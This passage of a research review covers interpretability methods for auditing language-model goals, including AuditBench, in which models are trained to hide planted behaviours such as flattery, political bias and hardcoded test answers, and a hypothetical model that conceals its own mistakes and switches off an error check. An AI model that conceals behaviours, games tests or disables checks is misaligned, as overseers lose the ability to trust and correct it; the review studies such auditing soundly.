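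Compared with their standard NLAs, this reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 84% to 72% on Qwen, from 78% to 61% on Gemma and from 81% to 73% on Apertus, a Swiss open model. The descriptions remained about as useful. But most claims were still unsupported or contradicted, and the new reward doesn't measure truth either. Denamganaï suggests rewarding the verbaliser for descriptions that distinguish true accounts from closely matched false ones, which would require accounts already known to be true.

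Dingeto instead changes how the model under study is trained. Additional linear predictors keep chosen facts readable in its activations, so a probe can later check the verbaliser's descriptions against them. On Pythia-160M, the probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. It still reached 0.95 when an adversary edited false descriptions to maximise the reconstruction score, while the ordinary model's probe fell to chance. However, the researcher has to choose the facts beforehand and supply the right answers, which is possible for the words in a text but not for whether a model is trying to please its grader.

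Šekrst and Geld propose publishing the identifying and explanatory parts of each description separately, and marking an explanation as a hypothesis until it passes an intervention test. They suggest a quick version of this test based on the rabbit experiment. The researcher edits the explanation and passes both versions through the reconstructor. If the rebuilt activation stays the same, the score does not support the explanation. If it changes, she can steer the model with the difference between the two activations and see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Lek and colleagues cite an August 2026 study in which descriptions are also judged by whether they help predict behaviour.

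The steering test can refute an explanation, but it can't always distinguish between two. For example, the successful edit from "reward" to "penalty" is consistent with a model that wants the reward and with one that interprets the scoring formula as an instruction from its developer.

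## Searches for concepts that humans have no word for

The state that guides a model may match neither "it wants the reward" nor "it is following its developer's instructions," though both are easy to say in English. Because every description so far has used human words, a researcher who finds a feature with no human equivalent will tend to dismiss it as noise or give it the nearest familiar name.

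Label scores make both mistakes more likely, because they tend to be higher for features that a short, familiar phrase can describe. A feature that tracks something unfamiliar could score well under the label "politeness" if the two overlap, just as a secrecy feature can under the label "deception". If a feature resembles no human concept, even its best label might score little better than a label for a meaningless feature. A researcher who discards low-scoring features will then be left only with features that have human names, even if the network also represents concepts that have none. A larger dictionary may not help, because feature splitting could divide an unfamiliar concept into pieces with familiar names.

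But a low score is not evidence of an unfamiliar concept either. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) discusses a 2018 finding that neither people nor standard measures could distinguish certain explanations of a trained network from those of an untrained one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim suggest that the explanations may really be the same, or that the measures may be unable to describe the machine's concepts. The second suggestion could excuse any method's failure, so it needs evidence that doesn't depend on finding the right words.

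### Addition on a circle

*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) describes unexpected structure in a very small network, a one-layer transformer that had learned to add two numbers modulo 113. This means giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so the answer for 100 and 50 is 37. Most people would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more, so a researcher might look for one feature that represents the total and another that represents whether it is at least 113.

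The network used trigonometry instead. For a few whole numbers $k$, it represented each input $a$ as a point on a circle, at the angle $w_k a$ with $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. It then combined the two inputs using identities such as

$$\cos(w_k(a+b)) = \cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b) - \sin(w_k a)\sin(w_k b).$$

This gives the point for the sum. Since 113 steps lead back to the starting point, the network does not need to subtract anything. Its score for each possible answer $c$ was roughly a weighted sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the chosen values of $k$. Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right remainder and is smaller otherwise.

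Nanda and colleagues found this by noticing that the network's activations rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs increased, and that a few frequencies accounted for most of the pattern. Removing those frequencies ruined the network's answers, while removing the others did not. The usual list of most activating inputs would have helped little. A wave with $k = 42$, for example, repeats every 2.7 numbers, so the inputs at its peaks look arbitrary.

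The data therefore showed that the obvious description was wrong, in a task small enough for researchers to check all 12,769 pairs of inputs. But the network used sines and cosines, which are human concepts, even if few people would have looked for them there. The result is not an example of a network using a concept that nobody has.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that people lack in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Their method finds a concept without naming it:

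1. Choose positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagree about the best move, so that any concept found is one the program learned late.
2. Compare the network's activations along the continuation that AlphaZero preferred, $z_t^+$, with those along worse ones, $z_t^-$. Find the vector $v$ with the smallest sum of absolute entries for which $v \cdot z_t^+ \geq v \cdot z_t^-$ at every step $t$.
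3. Test whether the concept can be taught. Take an earlier version of the network that chooses AlphaZero's move in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplify the concept, train it on some of these positions, and test it on the rest. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. Test whether the concept is new. Try to rebuild $v$ from patterns of activation in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games, and keep it only if AlphaZero's games always give the smaller error. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

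Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters ($0.024 \times 0.729 \approx 0.017$). The teaching test is a good way to exclude noise, because it needs no words and a candidate can fail it. Networks that Schut and colleagues trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less on the positions that exemplified the concept.

They then tried to teach the concepts to four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

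| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but each round had only 12 or 16 puzzles, and the gains were five, three, two and one more correct answers. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have picked up AlphaZero's general style instead of the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues controlled for this in their experiment with networks, but they describe no control group of players who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions.

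It is also unclear how far the concepts were beyond human words. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5 to provoke a pawn move, then retreats it to its natural square. The pawn move weakens the protection around Black's king, which makes a queen sacrifice possible a few moves later. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its natural square, and called AlphaZero's idea "clever" on seeing it. Schut and colleagues note that provoking weaknesses this way is not new, but that the sacrifice it prepares is unusual. They conclude that AlphaZero often combines known ideas in ways that break the principles people learn. This is better evidence for unfamiliar combinations of concepts than for concepts with no human counterpart. The teaching test may also have removed the strangest candidates, since it keeps only concepts that a weaker network can learn from examples.

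### New words and new lessons

Schut and colleagues used puzzles to avoid putting the concepts into words. Hewitt and colleagues would prefer to add new words to the language. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where their concepts seem to coincide. If a neuron tracks whether a film review is favourable, they would call its concept "sentiment$_M$", with M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. They accept that existing words may be enough to capture any concept in a long description, but think that relying on such descriptions would make reasoning too cumbersome, as it would if people had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one.

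They tested the idea on Gemma by adding a new word to its vocabulary and training only that word's vector. To capture what Gemma rates as a good answer, they had it score several of its answers to each question, then trained the word "good$_M$" to make answers like the highest-scoring ones more likely than answers like the lowest-scoring ones. Gemma's scores averaged 3.8 out of 5 when they asked for "extremely good$_M$" answers and 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not good$_M$" ones. When asked for an "extremely not good$_M$" tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused on safety grounds. Refusals were often among its lowest-scoring answers, but few people who asked for a bad recipe would expect a refusal.

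The difference in scores is small, and Hewitt and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept. They still had to read the answers to learn what the new word meant. A new word can keep a researcher from settling on a familiar name too early, but so can an SAE feature's number. The advantage of a word is that she can use it in sentences, including ones the training did not cover, such as those with "not".

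Ayonrinde (2025) proposes teaching machine concepts to people. In a related paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms a network learns when it generalises. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless it is true. If the principle is true, the limits of a researcher's present vocabulary are temporary. The chess study fits the conjecture but can't establish it, because Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that they could teach. Hewitt and colleagues mention a reason for doubt: nobody yet knows how to reason about why one meaningless word in a prompt can completely change a model's response.

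Teaching also requires a way to check what the student has learned. In chess, researchers can compare the student's moves with AlphaZero's. For a feature in a language model, they could show the student examples and ask her to predict whether the feature is active on new texts, without asking her to name it.

### What a model can put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked which of a model's internal states the model itself can put into words. Their Jacobian lens estimates how a small change to an activation $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, would affect the final layer at that position and later ones, on average over 1,000 texts:

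$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t.$$

The researchers multiply an activation by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's usual output step. This ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the activation disposes the model to say it, now or later. For example, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked highly. When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

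A combination of up to about 25 such directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. Even for concepts with ordinary names, it accounted for only about 6–7% of the variance in the activation pattern, so it cannot be inferred that the remaining variance consists of concepts without names.

Line breaks are a better example of unspoken processing. When Sonnet continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke them in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model had been using a quantity that the lens did not show. But people have a word for line length, and the model could also express it when asked.

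The lens can't identify a concept that has no name, because each of its directions corresponds to a token. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a plan might not show up clearly if its main concept has no single-token name. They also couldn't interpret some readouts, and don't know whether these are noise, concepts without single-token names, or something meaningful that they failed to recognise.

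Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition, replicated the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In his contribution to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, he expects the lens to miss concepts that match no token. He reports preliminary evidence that Chinese characters for "what does this mean", which a reader could easily have dismissed as noise, become active on ambiguous sentences and affect how the model processes them.

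*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) extended the lens to phrases such as "black hole", for which the original shows only "black". The method has the model complete the first token into candidate phrases, then compares an activation for each candidate with the one under study. Across five models, it ranked the right phrase in the top ten for an average of 36.6% of 2,400 prompts, or 54.5% with a different lens. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, the figure was between 80.2% and 98.8%, depending on the model and lens. The comparison therefore works well when the candidates include the right description, but they can't include one for a concept that no phrase describes.

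### Could a concept be wholly untranslatable?

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that the idea of a wholly untranslatable set of concepts makes no sense. To interpret a stranger's speech, a listener has to work out at the same time what the stranger believes and what the words mean. She can do this only by assuming that the stranger is right about most of what they can both see. If she could translate nothing, she would have no reason to think the sounds were a language.

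Davidson thought that partial failures of translation don't reveal a different set of concepts. In his example, a ketch sails past and a companion admires the "handsome yawl". Ketches and yawls both have two masts, in slightly different positions. The companion may have misjudged the position of a mast, or he may use the word "yawl" differently. The listener can choose between these explanations only because she and her companion agree about so much else. Davidson saw no sharp line between a difference in concepts and a difference in beliefs.

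The argument applies to directions in a network only by analogy, because a direction is not a sentence that someone has spoken. Still, a researcher who can say nothing about when a direction is active or what it does has no grounds for calling it a concept. The chess study met this requirement, because people could see which positions exemplified a concept and which moves it favoured.

Thomas Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that there may be truths people can't understand. If everyone had the permanent mental age of a nine-year-old, nobody would understand general relativity, but it would still be true. This seems right, though it doesn't help a researcher recognise a concept that humans can't understand.

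Kuhn replied in a 1983 paper that rival theories usually differ over a small group of connected terms and share most of the rest. No modern word translates "phlogiston", the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning materials released, but a historian can learn to use the word as they did. This example supports the proposal to teach people machine concepts as well as translate them. Kuhn's view also suggests that partial mismatches are more likely than complete ones. They are harder to notice too, because a researcher with a nearly correct label may not realise that anything is missing.

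### When "wants approval" is only the nearest name

A label for a goal can be nearly correct too. Suppose researchers find a state that guides a coding model's choices and label it "wants approval". The state might instead track the probability that nothing after the answer will count as an objection. During training, answers that earn approval also tend to avoid objections, so both descriptions fit.

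A model that seeks approval and one that avoids objections would act differently if each found a mistake in its earlier work that nobody else had seen. The first might report the mistake and be thanked for its honesty, while the second would have a reason not to mention it. In an automated system where no person reads the output, the second might also switch off a check that produces error messages. "Avoids objections" is still an English phrase, but the real state might take a page of conditions to describe, or have no description that anyone has thought of.

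If the two descriptions predict the same choice in 190 of 200 test tasks, "wants approval" could be right 95% of the time, and the researcher might attribute the ten failures to chance. She can check this by writing more tasks like those ten. If the model's choices keep differing from the label's predictions in the same way, the failures are not random, and she has learned something about the state before finding a name for it. In the meantime, she could call it "approval$_M$" and list the situations where she has tested it, so that nobody relies on the ordinary meaning of "approval" in untested situations.

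## Blind audits and preregistered predictions

A researcher who labels a state "wants approval" also decides which tests to run, which failures to attribute to chance and when to stop looking for mistakes. Even if she is honest, each decision can lean towards the answer she expects. Scientists in other fields have two standard protections against this, blinding and preregistration. Blinding keeps the person making the decisions from knowing which answer each decision favours. Preregistration requires her to write down her hypothesis, her analysis and what would count as evidence against the hypothesis before she sees the results.

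### Hidden answers in physics

Particle physicists often blind themselves by having a computer add a secret number to the quantity they are measuring. They can still look for errors and estimate the uncertainty, but they can't tell whether a correction moves the result towards the value they expect. Once they agree that the analysis is finished, they remove the secret number and publish the result. Without this precaution, a team may search hard for errors until the result matches what they expect and then stop searching.

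Gravitational-wave physicists have also blinded themselves to whether a signal is real. In 2010, a small group secretly added a fake signal to the data from the LIGO and Virgo detectors. Their colleagues found it and drafted a paper before learning in 2011 that it was artificial. The test showed that the search could find such a signal even when the people running it could not have adjusted it to give the right answer.

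Blinding does not correct an assumption built into the instrument, so it would not help a physicist who tests mercury's expansion with a mercury thermometer.

### Positive results in psychology

Psychologists use a strict form of preregistration called the registered report, in which a journal reviews a study and decides whether to publish it before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

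The 96% is hard to believe for another reason. Scheel, in *Positive result rates in psychology*, points out that psychology studies are notorious for low statistical power, meaning they often miss real effects. If a typical study has a 50% chance of detecting a real effect, researchers should find support for only about half their hypotheses, even if every one is true. Some researchers must be leaving failures unpublished, or changing the analysis or the hypothesis after seeing the data.

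Researchers were not randomly assigned to a format, and some may have chosen a registered report because they doubted the hypothesis. Scheel and colleagues therefore call reduced bias a plausible factor in the difference. But the comparison shows why readers need to know how results reach publication. Suppose ordinary papers support true hypotheses 98% of the time and false ones 93% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is then only 1.05. If registered reports support true hypotheses 80% of the time and false ones 20% of the time, the ratio is 4.

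### Preregistered studies of neural networks

Interpretability researchers distinguish between exploring and confirming. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes exploratory patching as a sweep through a model's parts to find which ones matter, and confirmatory patching as an experiment that changes many parts together to verify a proposed circuit. But a researcher who hasn't preregistered her prediction can still try ten circuits, confirm one and report only that one.

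*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and Goldstein, 2018), an early preregistered study of interpretability, tested people rather than networks. It showed 3,800 participants models that made identical predictions but differed in how much of their inner workings people could see. Seeing inside a model made people worse at noticing its sizeable mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

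Several studies from 2026 preregister claims about the networks themselves, and some of their predictions failed. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) predicted which rules a network would keep through training and listed seven results that would count as refutations. Two of them occurred. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports two registered outcomes that the researchers "would have preferred not to fire". *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which compares representations across models, lists every failed prediction, although ten of its registered files are not yet public. These registrations are mostly dated files in the researchers' own code repositories, where a date is easier to alter than in a public registry.

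*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* found that a simple rule could pass tests of feature labels without using the labels. It also registered a test of whether this flaw changes which features score best, using one commercial scorer and 49 features. Scores on the flawed examples had a rank correlation of 0.51 with a measure of the flaw, but 0.73 with scores on clean examples. The registered verdict was "ranking harm not shown", which went against the paper's own concern.

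*Before the Choice* (2026) is the nearest equivalent to a physicist's blind analysis. It examines a model's activations before the model makes a choice, looking for signs of what lies ahead. The researchers fixed their protocol and 16 predictors, ran the model on 4,800 test cases, and kept the activations separate from the answers until a single scoring run. They went ahead even though their main probe had scored only 0.030 on practice data, where chance was about 0.028.

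### A registered test for hidden malice

The preregistered study closest to the subject of goals examines the motives that language models attribute to someone else. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) used a story in which a doctor reports a colleague for billing an insurer for treatment the colleague never gave. Language models generally credit the doctor with more concern for others than people do, and with less self-interest and less desire to harm the colleague. A model might represent little malice in the doctor, or it might represent the malice but leave it out of its answer.

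Wu and Shi registered these alternatives on the public registry AsPredicted, along with a rule for deciding between them. They trained a probe for each motive on 70 everyday events, each written in four versions that differ only in the sentence giving the person's motive. They applied the probes to Gemma 4 12B just before it rated the doctor's motives, and put the probe readings and the ratings on the same scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 is the level for texts that state its opposite. If the model withheld a motive, its rating should be lower than the probe reading. The table gives the results for a doctor who reports the fraud within the clinic.

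| Motive | Probe reading | Model's rating | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harming the colleague | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.12 (−0.12 to 0.06) |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.05 (−0.21 to 0.13) |
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | +0.49 (0.28 to 0.70) |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | +0.74 (0.58 to 0.97) |

The results suggest that the model exaggerates virtue but give no clear sign that it withholds malice. The probe for harm would probably have detected malice, because its reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01 when the story stated that the doctor wanted to harm his colleague. But the estimate for that motive lies at the very end of its interval, so the model may withhold malice slightly. The probe for self-interest is less convincing, because its reading rose by only 0.03 when Wu and Shi made the two doctors rivals for a job, while the model's rating of self-interest rose by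 0.50.

Registration prevented Wu and Shi from adjusting the analysis to suit the final data, but those data were unlikely to surprise them. They had developed the method in a pilot with the same model and story, and the registered run changed only the invented people the model was told to imitate. Its results were within 0.02 of the pilot's. A new story or a different model would have made the prediction riskier. Registration also can't establish that the probes measure motives rather than something that occurs alongside them in the 70 events.

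### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

In an auditing game, one group trains a behaviour into a model and another has to find it without knowing what it is. The correct answer is fixed in advance, so the investigators can't adjust it to match what they find. Human teams can play only once per model, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used a language model as the investigator in *AuditBench*. They cite a 2025 audit by Marks and colleagues in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective.

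They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 behaviours. One version always flatters the user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and another makes impossible programming problems look solved by writing the test answers into the code. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways:

- **Demonstrations.** They trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant behaves in the chosen way, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
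- **Documents.** They trained it on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

They then trained the models not to confess. One method used only examples of concealment, while a stronger one, KTO, also penalised examples of confession. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training concealment gave 56 models.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It then made ten predictions, and a language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs. With ten guesses, the investigator could name a familiar behaviour such as flattery by luck, so the differences between tools are more informative than the success rates.

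| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text without conversation formatting. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's reply. The helper is another language model that writes up to 100 varied prompts and collects the responses. It makes a large difference because investigators often left their tools unused. Without the helper, they did not use text completion at all in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

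Tools that read or change activations did less well. SAEs added little for any type of model, though they helped in some cases. For example, one model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose active features had labels about regulation and AI governance. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 with text completion and a helper, which require no access to activations.

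Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models and included those 12 in the reported results. The model that is sceptical of regulation is one of the 12, so its result may overstate how well the SAE tool would work on a new behaviour.

### When the judge knows the answer

Sheshadri and colleagues chose settings for their tools using a language model that was told the planted behaviour and judged whether a tool's output was evidence for it. One tool, honesty steering, adds the difference between a model's activations on an honest and a dishonest answer. They set its strength by how well it drew out evidence of the planted behaviour while keeping the text coherent. In the blind game, this steering reduced the investigators' success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. The steered models often produced confessions to faults they did not have, and the investigators spent their time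 on these false leads.

A judge who knows the answer can recognise a true confession among false ones, but a blind investigator can't. Published examples have the same problem when a researcher who already suspects a behaviour picks the feature or description that fits it. For the model that writes test answers into its code, the SAE results included a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". That label is an obvious clue to anyone who knows the behaviour, but the investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

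Investigators also misnamed what they found. One model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigators interpreted it as sycophancy, the nearest familiar label, and gave the wrong answer.

### How the search list changes the findings

For each model, Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri's 106 default scenarios and gave the investigator the 50 transcripts that seemed most concerning or bizarre. The table shows the effect of providing these transcripts for two behaviours, with 64 runs for each.

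| Planted behaviour | Found by chatting alone | Found with Petri's transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 | 41 |
| Withholds information that could help someone harm animals | 60 | 37 |

The transcripts helped the investigator find a behaviour that emerges over several turns of conversation, but they made it miss one it would normally have found. Investigators that read the summaries questioned the model roughly a third as often as those without them. Half of the investigators with summaries used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. Investigators without Petri almost never raised that idea.

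The default scenarios mostly involve opportunities for serious sabotage. A researcher who uses such a list has decided what kinds of misconduct to look for, and the list can also affect what she looks for afterwards, so finding no concern for animals is weak evidence that the model has none. She could reduce the problem by having one investigator work before seeing the list and another work from it, then combining their findings.

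### Why written descriptions help internal tools

Tools that read or change activations helped most on models that were trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training. Average success on these models was 46.9% with the tools and 40.2% with chatting alone. The tools made almost no difference on models trained on demonstrations and given the same concealment training. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered success by 3.5 percentage points on models trained on documents and 3.8 points on models trained on demonstrations.

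The training documents may explain the advantage. A model trained on 40,000 documents about PRISM-4's scepticism towards regulation learns to associate PRISM-4 with those words, as well as to behave accordingly. SAE labels and the answers of an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations) are also made of words, so these tools may be finding the description that the trainers supplied. A model trained on demonstrations could learn the same behaviour without representing a description of it.

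The results for text completion fit this explanation, since the document-trained models had been trained to continue documents. With a helper, text completion succeeded on 86.6% of runs on the document-trained models with weaker concealment training, and on 82.6% with stronger. These models also confessed more readily than the models trained on demonstrations. The tools were developed on 12 models that included both kinds, so the choice of those models can't easily explain the difference between document-trained and demonstration-trained models. But none of the 12 had received the stronger concealment training, which could help explain why the tools did badly on models that had.

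A researcher could test the explanation by training a model on documents about a behaviour that PRISM-4 no longer shows, then checking that the trained model doesn't show it either. If the tools still reported the behaviour, they would be detecting the content of the documents rather than how the model behaves. This matters for auditing an ordinary model because nobody has supplied a description of its hidden goals.

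### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested internal tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. Its method, CHIVE, runs a model on thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations. An investigator model picks out unexpected behaviours, edits the prompts to find what causes them, and measures how often each behaviour occurs before and after the edit.

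Google's Gemma 3 27B explained the function randomNum(max, min), which picks a random whole number from 0 up to, but not including, the first input, then adds the second. For example, randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, for example as 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses was wrong, which suggests that the names "max" and "min" had caused the errors.

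Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into a prediction test:

1. Each claim states that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points.
2. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They discarded cases in between, where chance variation could decide the answer.
3. The model that described the edit didn't know its effect, so it could not give the answer away.
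4. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also consult an SAE, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder (NLA) up to five times.

They scored the predictions by AUROC and repeated the test with predictors from two other companies. The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma.

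| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved on reading the transcript, and two of them lowered Gemini's score considerably. The results were similar for a second model, Qwen3-8B. Allowing more tool calls, showing more tokens and having another model improve the prompts overnight did not help. This is strong evidence against the tools on this task, because the measured effects of the edits determined the correct answers and any useful information could have raised the score.

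One reason for the failure is that the NLA's descriptions almost never stated that the edited part of the prompt caused the behaviour, though they usually mentioned both. Among 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the descriptions chosen by the predictor stated a causal link for only 3. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. But adding these clues to the predictions from the transcript raised the AUROC by only 0.001, so they provided almost no useful information beyond what was already in the transcript.

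Plausible descriptions could also mislead the predictor. In one example from an earlier run, a user asked about the goals of streamers on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma chose "xqc". That name was a default setting for an unrelated tool elsewhere in the prompt, and changing the setting stopped Gemma from choosing it. The predictor noticed the setting and answered correctly without the NLA, but when it was given the NLA's descriptions, which mentioned famous streamers, it thought that Gemma had just picked a famous streamer.

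### What CHIVE leaves open

Karvonen and colleagues stress that their test is only a proxy. Anyone who can run the model can edit the prompt and observe the effect instead of predicting it, but internal tools are most useful when no such experiment is available. For example, an unspoken suspicion of being tested may have no single cause in the prompt that an editor can remove. The researchers consider failure on easier cases a bad sign for harder ones, which seems reasonable if the tools need the same abilities in both.

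Their rules also excluded steering and patching, because a predictor that could change activations could approximate the experiment instead of predicting its result. All three tools read activations, so the result does not apply to circuit tracing, which also uses the network's weights. The activations might contain the information in a form that current tools cannot extract. Karvonen and colleagues also do not know the highest achievable score, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

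Another defence of these tools is that they help researchers think of explanations, which other methods can then test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used NLAs to explain a model's behaviour, including the replies in Russian and the planned rhymes. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five possible explanations. In every case, both models included the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The NLA may therefore have added less to these discoveries than it seemed. But Karvonen and colleagues knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, and the details they chose could have made the causes easier to guess.

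The same kinds of tools do better in auditing games because training on a narrow behaviour often leaves a concept active that appears nowhere in the prompt. If a model has been trained to keep a word secret, for example, an investigator can look for concepts that are active at the start of its reply but absent from the conversation. In an ordinary case such as randomNum, the cause is in the prompt among many other things, and the investigator has to work out which of them matters.

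### What the answer key can settle

An auditing game can show whether a tool finds what the trainers planted, and honesty steering clearly failed this test. But the trainers decide which answers are correct, so if an investigator finds a genuine fault that Llama had before the training, the judge counts it as a wrong answer. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

The key can also leave out something the trainers taught the model by accident. When Sheshadri and colleagues searched the investigators' transcripts for unintended behaviours, they found that some models continued past the end of their reply and invented the user's next message. This occurred in about 20% of the transcripts they sampled, almost all from models with the stronger concealment training. On average, 11% of the training pairs had mistakenly taught the models to write user messages. The researchers corrected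 the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. This fault was conspicuous enough to trace, but an accidental change in a model's goals might be much harder to notice.

The game also does not test whether "goal" is the right word for what the trainers planted. According to the answer key, one model "secretly wants" users to become attached to it, but the demonstrations only show an assistant encouraging attachment. A model could learn to pursue attachment, or merely to write in an intimate style. An investigator who predicted that the model encourages attachment would presumably be marked correct in either case.

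A game could test the difference if the trainers produced two groups of models that behave alike in ordinary conversations but differ elsewhere. One group would encourage attachment by whatever means worked, including coldness toward users who respond to it, while the other would be intimate with everyone. Blind investigators would see activations only from the ordinary conversations and predict how each model treats users who respond to coldness. If they succeeded with models trained by several methods, their tool would be detecting something that guides behaviour in new situations. Whether that counts as a goal would still depend on how much flexibility and persistence a goal requires.
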